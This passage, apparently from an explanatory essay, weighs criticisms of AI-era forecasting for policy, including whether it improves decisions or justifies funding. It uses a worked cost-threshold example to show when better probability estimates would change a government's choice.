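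Critics doubt that much of this work improves decisions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that a single probability is hard to use because decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change that. CSET makes a similar point about numbers without context, so it interviewed people involved in the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley before choosing what to forecast about that relationship. Harford thinks working through a forecast can be as valuable as the result, and a leader who just asks an AI system for a number misses that benefit.

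Other critics question whether forecasting research deserves its funding, since a claim that a forecast "informed" a policy doesn't show that the policy got better. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive agrees that such claims are not enough, but says the institute has advised AI companies and senior US security officials on work it can't make public. One public example is its 2022 tournament, which partly inspired a large funder to pay for better tests of AI. The chief executive also says governments will spend heavily on AI anyway, so even a modest improvement in their judgement could justify the cost of the research.

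Outsiders can't check the confidential examples, and advising officials doesn't necessarily help them make better choices. The argument about cost is stronger, particularly now that AI has made forecasts cheap. But cheap forecasts could give leaders false confidence on questions that nobody has a good record of forecasting.

Alternatively, governments can look for policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend scenarios partly to test whether a policy holds up in very different futures. Suppose backup systems for hospitals and payments cost $2 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in a major cyber crisis. The systems are worth buying if the chance of a crisis is above 2/50, or 4%, so a pessimist who says 40% and a sceptic who says 5% should both support them. They would also help in an ordinary power cut.

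For a measure that prevents the same damage but costs $10 billion, the threshold is 20%, so the pessimist and the sceptic would disagree. Better forecasts are worth paying for when, as here, a plausible change in the probability would change the decision.
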